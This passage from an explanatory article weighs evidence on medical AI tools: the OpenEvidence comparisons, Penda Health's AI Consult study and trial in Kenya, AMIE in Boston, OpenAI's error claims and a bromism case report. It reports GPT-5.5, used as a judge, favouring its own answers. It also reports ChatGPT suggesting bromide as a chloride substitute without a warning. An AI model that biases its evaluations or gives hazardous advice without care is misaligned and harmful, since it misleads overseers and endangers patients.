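Each study drew its real queries from users of one kind of product. Oermann's came from a hospital's version of ChatGPT, and clinicians may well ask ChatGPT and OpenEvidence different things. But this can't fully explain the conflicting results, because OpenEvidence also came out ahead on the 187 HealthBench questions that Feng and colleagues included (+14.1 for accuracy), although it had done worse than the general models on HealthBench in Oermann's study. Feng's study also used newer models and compared answers in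 pairs, while Oermann's physicians scored each answer separately.

The use of AI judges is another difference, though probably not the decisive one. When Feng and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude repeat the physicians' comparisons, the models mostly agreed with the physicians about which system was best but ranked the others poorly. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers, and its rankings had an average Kendall's tau of −0.20 with the physicians'. A jury of models did little better, at −0.07.

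The second study has its own conflict of interest. Its authors have no affiliation with OpenEvidence, but the company supplied the questions and recruited and paid the physicians. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and 1.2% completed the survey. Physicians without an OpenEvidence account also preferred its answers, though by a smaller margin, so familiarity doesn't explain the whole result. Length may explain some of GPT-5.5's poor results, because its answer was shorter in 83% of its comparisons and every system did better on accuracy when its answer was longer. The typical physician spent about two minutes on a comparison, too little to look much up, so the accuracy ratings are mostly informed impressions.

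The two studies that used real questions did not establish which system was best. The questions in both came from clinicians, so neither study shows how the systems would handle a first message from the man with "indigestion".

### An assistant that checks clinicians' notes

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with three years of training and a supervised year of practice. Its tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o during the visit. A green mark means no concerns, and a yellow mark offers advice that the officer can ignore. A red alert interrupts the officer, who must acknowledge it but can keep the original plan. If an officer recorded chest pain and sweating in a 55-year-old and prescribed an antacid, the tool should show a red alert.

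In early 2025 Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without it. Physicians who did not know about the tool read the records of 5,666 visits and marked clinically meaningful errors.

| Type of error | Relative reduction with the tool | Visits needed to avoid one error |
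|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% | 11.3 |
| Choice of tests | 10.3% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 13.9 |

The software alone did not produce these reductions. In the first month, clinicians often left red alerts unresolved, and treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could be chance. Penda then coached the clinicians and showed each of them how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert dropped from 35–40% to 20%. The figures in the table come from this second period.

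The raters saw only what the clinician had written down, so a tool that prompts fuller notes can improve the ratings without changing the care. The largest reduction in errors was in history-taking, which fits this explanation. Pairs of raters also agreed only modestly about whether a visit contained an error (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29). Since they didn't know which visits had used the tool, their disagreement more likely hid part of a real difference than created a false one. OpenAI funded the study, employs several of its authors and selected the raters.

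Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit and reached fewer than 40% of them. Of those reached, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be chance. The reported reductions imply that raters found a treatment error in roughly 57% of visits without the tool, yet about 96% of the patients reached from that group felt better. Many illnesses in primary care get better whatever the clinician does, and some of the errors may not have affected patients. A drop in the errors raters found therefore doesn't by itself show that patients were healthier.

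### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a later, larger test of patient outcomes, run at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned moves to emergency or higher-level care, missed diagnoses and deaths.

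Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results may differ in direction because the two groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 controls, while another had 90 and 585. If failures were more common at clinics where more of the patients were in the AI group, the adjustment would reverse the difference. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which is true only of the adjusted odds.

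The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, a lot to ask of a tool that comments on notes. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from *p*₁ to *p*₂, each group needs about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

patients, before any allowance for patients who share a clinician. A fall from 2% to 1% needs about 2,300 per group, and a fall from 2% to 1.5% needs about 10,800. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The trial therefore makes a very large benefit unlikely but can't rule out a modest one.

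Reviewers again preferred the records of clinicians who had the tool. Six Kenyan family physicians assessed 2,000 visits, and records from the AI group had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the notes and the treatment plan. Agweyu and colleagues found no improvement in particular decisions, such as whether febrile patients got the right antibiotics or people with high blood pressure started treatment, though some of these groups were small. Spending on antibiotics was 15 US cents lower per patient in the AI group, while running the model cost 4 cents.

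Some of the good advice went unused, as in the Oxford study. The family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers thought the clinician's choice about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 72% of cases. A more capable model might write better alerts, but they would help patients only if clinicians acted on them.

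Hospital admissions and deaths were rare, affecting 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group, and reviewers linked none to the tool. The trial excluded anyone who needed emergency care on arrival, so it provides little evidence of how the tool performs in emergencies, such as a possible heart attack.

### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Unlike AI Consult, which only advises clinicians, Google's AMIE talks to patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 test at a clinic at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. In the study, 100 adults chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms and offered possible diagnoses to discuss with the clinician, who received the transcript and a summary.

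A physician watched every conversation live, ready to stop it if the patient was distressed or at risk, and never had to. Even with no stops in 100 conversations, the true rate at which one would be needed could still be as high as about 3%. The supervising physicians added something on three occasions. They once checked symptoms to rule out an emergency and once clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, which nobody would do for someone using a chatbot alone at home. The third time, they corrected a date.

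The patients were also at lower risk than the general public. Clinic staff had already decided that none needed emergency care, and the study excluded pregnancy and mental-health complaints and required a computer and good English. This screening should have kept the man with chest pain from reaching AMIE, so the study can't show whether AMIE would have recognised his heart attack.

Eight weeks later, three physicians established each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records. AMIE had listed that diagnosis, or something very close, among up to seven possibilities for 88 of the 98 patients who kept their appointment (90%). The correct diagnosis was in the top three for about 75% of patients and first for 56%. These figures may overstate AMIE's accuracy, because the clinicians could read its suggestions before making their own diagnosis. For 52 patients no test confirmed the diagnosis,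 so the final diagnosis in effect rested on a clinician's judgement, which AMIE might have influenced. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher in this group.

Physicians who didn't know the source rated AMIE's lists of diagnoses about as highly as the clinicians' lists, and found no significant difference in the safety of the treatment plans. The clinicians' plans were more practical and more cost-effective. The clinicians had access to AMIE's work, so the study did not compare AMIE with doctors working alone. They also had the results of the physical examination, which AMIE lacked.

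Brodeur and colleagues had no control group, so they could not tell whether using AMIE improved patients' outcomes. A randomised study may eventually answer that. Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced one in February with Included Health, a US virtual care provider, in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. No results seem to be out yet.

### Errors that users notice

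OpenAI builds one of its factual tests from de-identified ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as wrong. It gives these conversations to a new model and checks whether the reply contains any factual error and whether it repeats the flagged one. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the flagged ones. The improvement was largest at very low reasoning settings, which is encouraging for people who use the default. However, the test covers all subjects, and the card gives no separate result for health.

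Flags are useful for finding mistakes but can't show how common mistakes are. Suppose that a share *e* of answers is wrong, that users flag a share *d* of the wrong answers, and that they mistakenly flag a share *f* of the correct ones. The share of answers with a flag is then

*ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*.

OpenAI can count the flags, but it doesn't know *d* or *f*. Even if users never flagged a correct answer, one flag per 1,000 answers could mean that 1% of answers are wrong and users flag a tenth of them, or that 10% are wrong and users flag a hundredth of them.

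Users are also likely to miss the errors that matter most. Someone who asks about their own prescription may notice that the chatbot got the drug's name wrong, but probably not that it overstated the maximum dose. If the chatbot tells the man with chest pain to take an antacid, he has no reason to flag the reply, because it agrees with what he already thought. If a model made fewer obvious mistakes but more subtle ones, users would flag it less often even though it had become more dangerous.

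### OpenAI's claims of June 2026

Automated monitoring can catch errors that users don't notice. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of ChatGPT's health responses flagged by its monitors for at least one factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months. The comparison drew on live traffic of billions of health messages a week, too many for chance to explain the drop. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 Instant to free users in May, which suggests that the change of model contributed.

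But OpenAI gives neither the starting rate nor the final one, so a fall of 71% could be from 10% of responses to 2.9%, or from 0.1% to 0.03%. The figure also depends on what the monitors can detect. If they detect invented studies but not wrong doses, and the new model improved only on invented studies, the monitored rate would fall much more than the true one. The monitors were also used to find factual problems, so an accurate reply that left out the need for an ambulance might pass.

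The same post contains the comparison in which a panel preferred GPT-5.5 Instant's replies to those written by physicians. The physicians had unlimited time and could use the internet, though not AI, so time pressure doesn't explain their lower ratings. Çıtak (2026) notes in *OpenAI improves health responses for free ChatGPT users* that OpenAI has not made either result available for external review.

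### The man who replaced salt with bromide

Case reports show what can happen after someone consults a chatbot. In 2025, Audrey Eichenberger and two colleagues described in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. He consulted ChatGPT and used sodium bromide in place of table salt for three months. He arrived at hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and later developed hallucinations. He had bromism, a form of bromide poisoning that was common a century ago but that few doctors now ever see.

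The doctors never saw the patient's conversation. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide but no specific health warning, and it didn't ask why they wanted to know. The purpose matters because bromide can be a sensible substitute for chloride in cleaning. A benchmark designer seems very unlikely to have thought of this case in advance, but now that it is known, a tester can write it up as a conversation and check whether new models ask what the substitute is for.

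The report does not show how often this happens. Nobody knows how many people have asked ChatGPT about replacing salt, how many received a warning, or how many took bromide without a doctor finding out. Doctors publish cases because they are unusual, and when a good answer prevents a poisoning, there is no case to publish.

Stories of benefit have the same weakness. A clinical officer at Penda told Michigan Public that AI Consult had prompted her to listen to the heart of a four-month-old boy with an apparent cold. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. The case illustrates how the tool can help, but only the trial could show whether such cases were common enough to change patients' results overall.

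### What researchers would need

To estimate how often a public chatbot gives harmful health advice, researchers need to count the harmful answers in a known number of conversations. According to OpenAI figures reported by Çıtak, more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week, but researchers can't calculate a rate from that total without a count of bad answers in the same group. A random sample of conversations would provide both numbers. If clinicians reviewed 3,000 randomly chosen health conversations and found a serious problem in 5%, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 0.8 percentage points.

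Even a perfect count of bad answers would not show how many people came to harm, because some users ignore the advice they get, good or bad. Researchers would have to ask a sample of consenting users what they did next and how they fared. The Kenyan trial suggests that this is feasible. Its research assistants phoned patients three and 14 days after the visit, kept trying those who didn't answer, and lost only about 1% of them to follow-up. Chatbot users might be harder to reach, but there is currently almost no evidence on how they fare. Even for the tools that clinicians use, Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak that there is not yet enough evidence to say any of them will make patients healthier.

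Only the developers can supply the conversations. Privacy is a serious obstacle, since health conversations are full of personal details, but it need not prevent all access. Feng and colleagues published their physicians' questions, with the answers and ratings, after a model had rewritten the questions to remove identifying information. Conversations with patients would need stricter protection, perhaps by having researchers work inside the developer's systems. The researchers should also choose the sample themselves, because a developer can influence the result through its choice of conversations.
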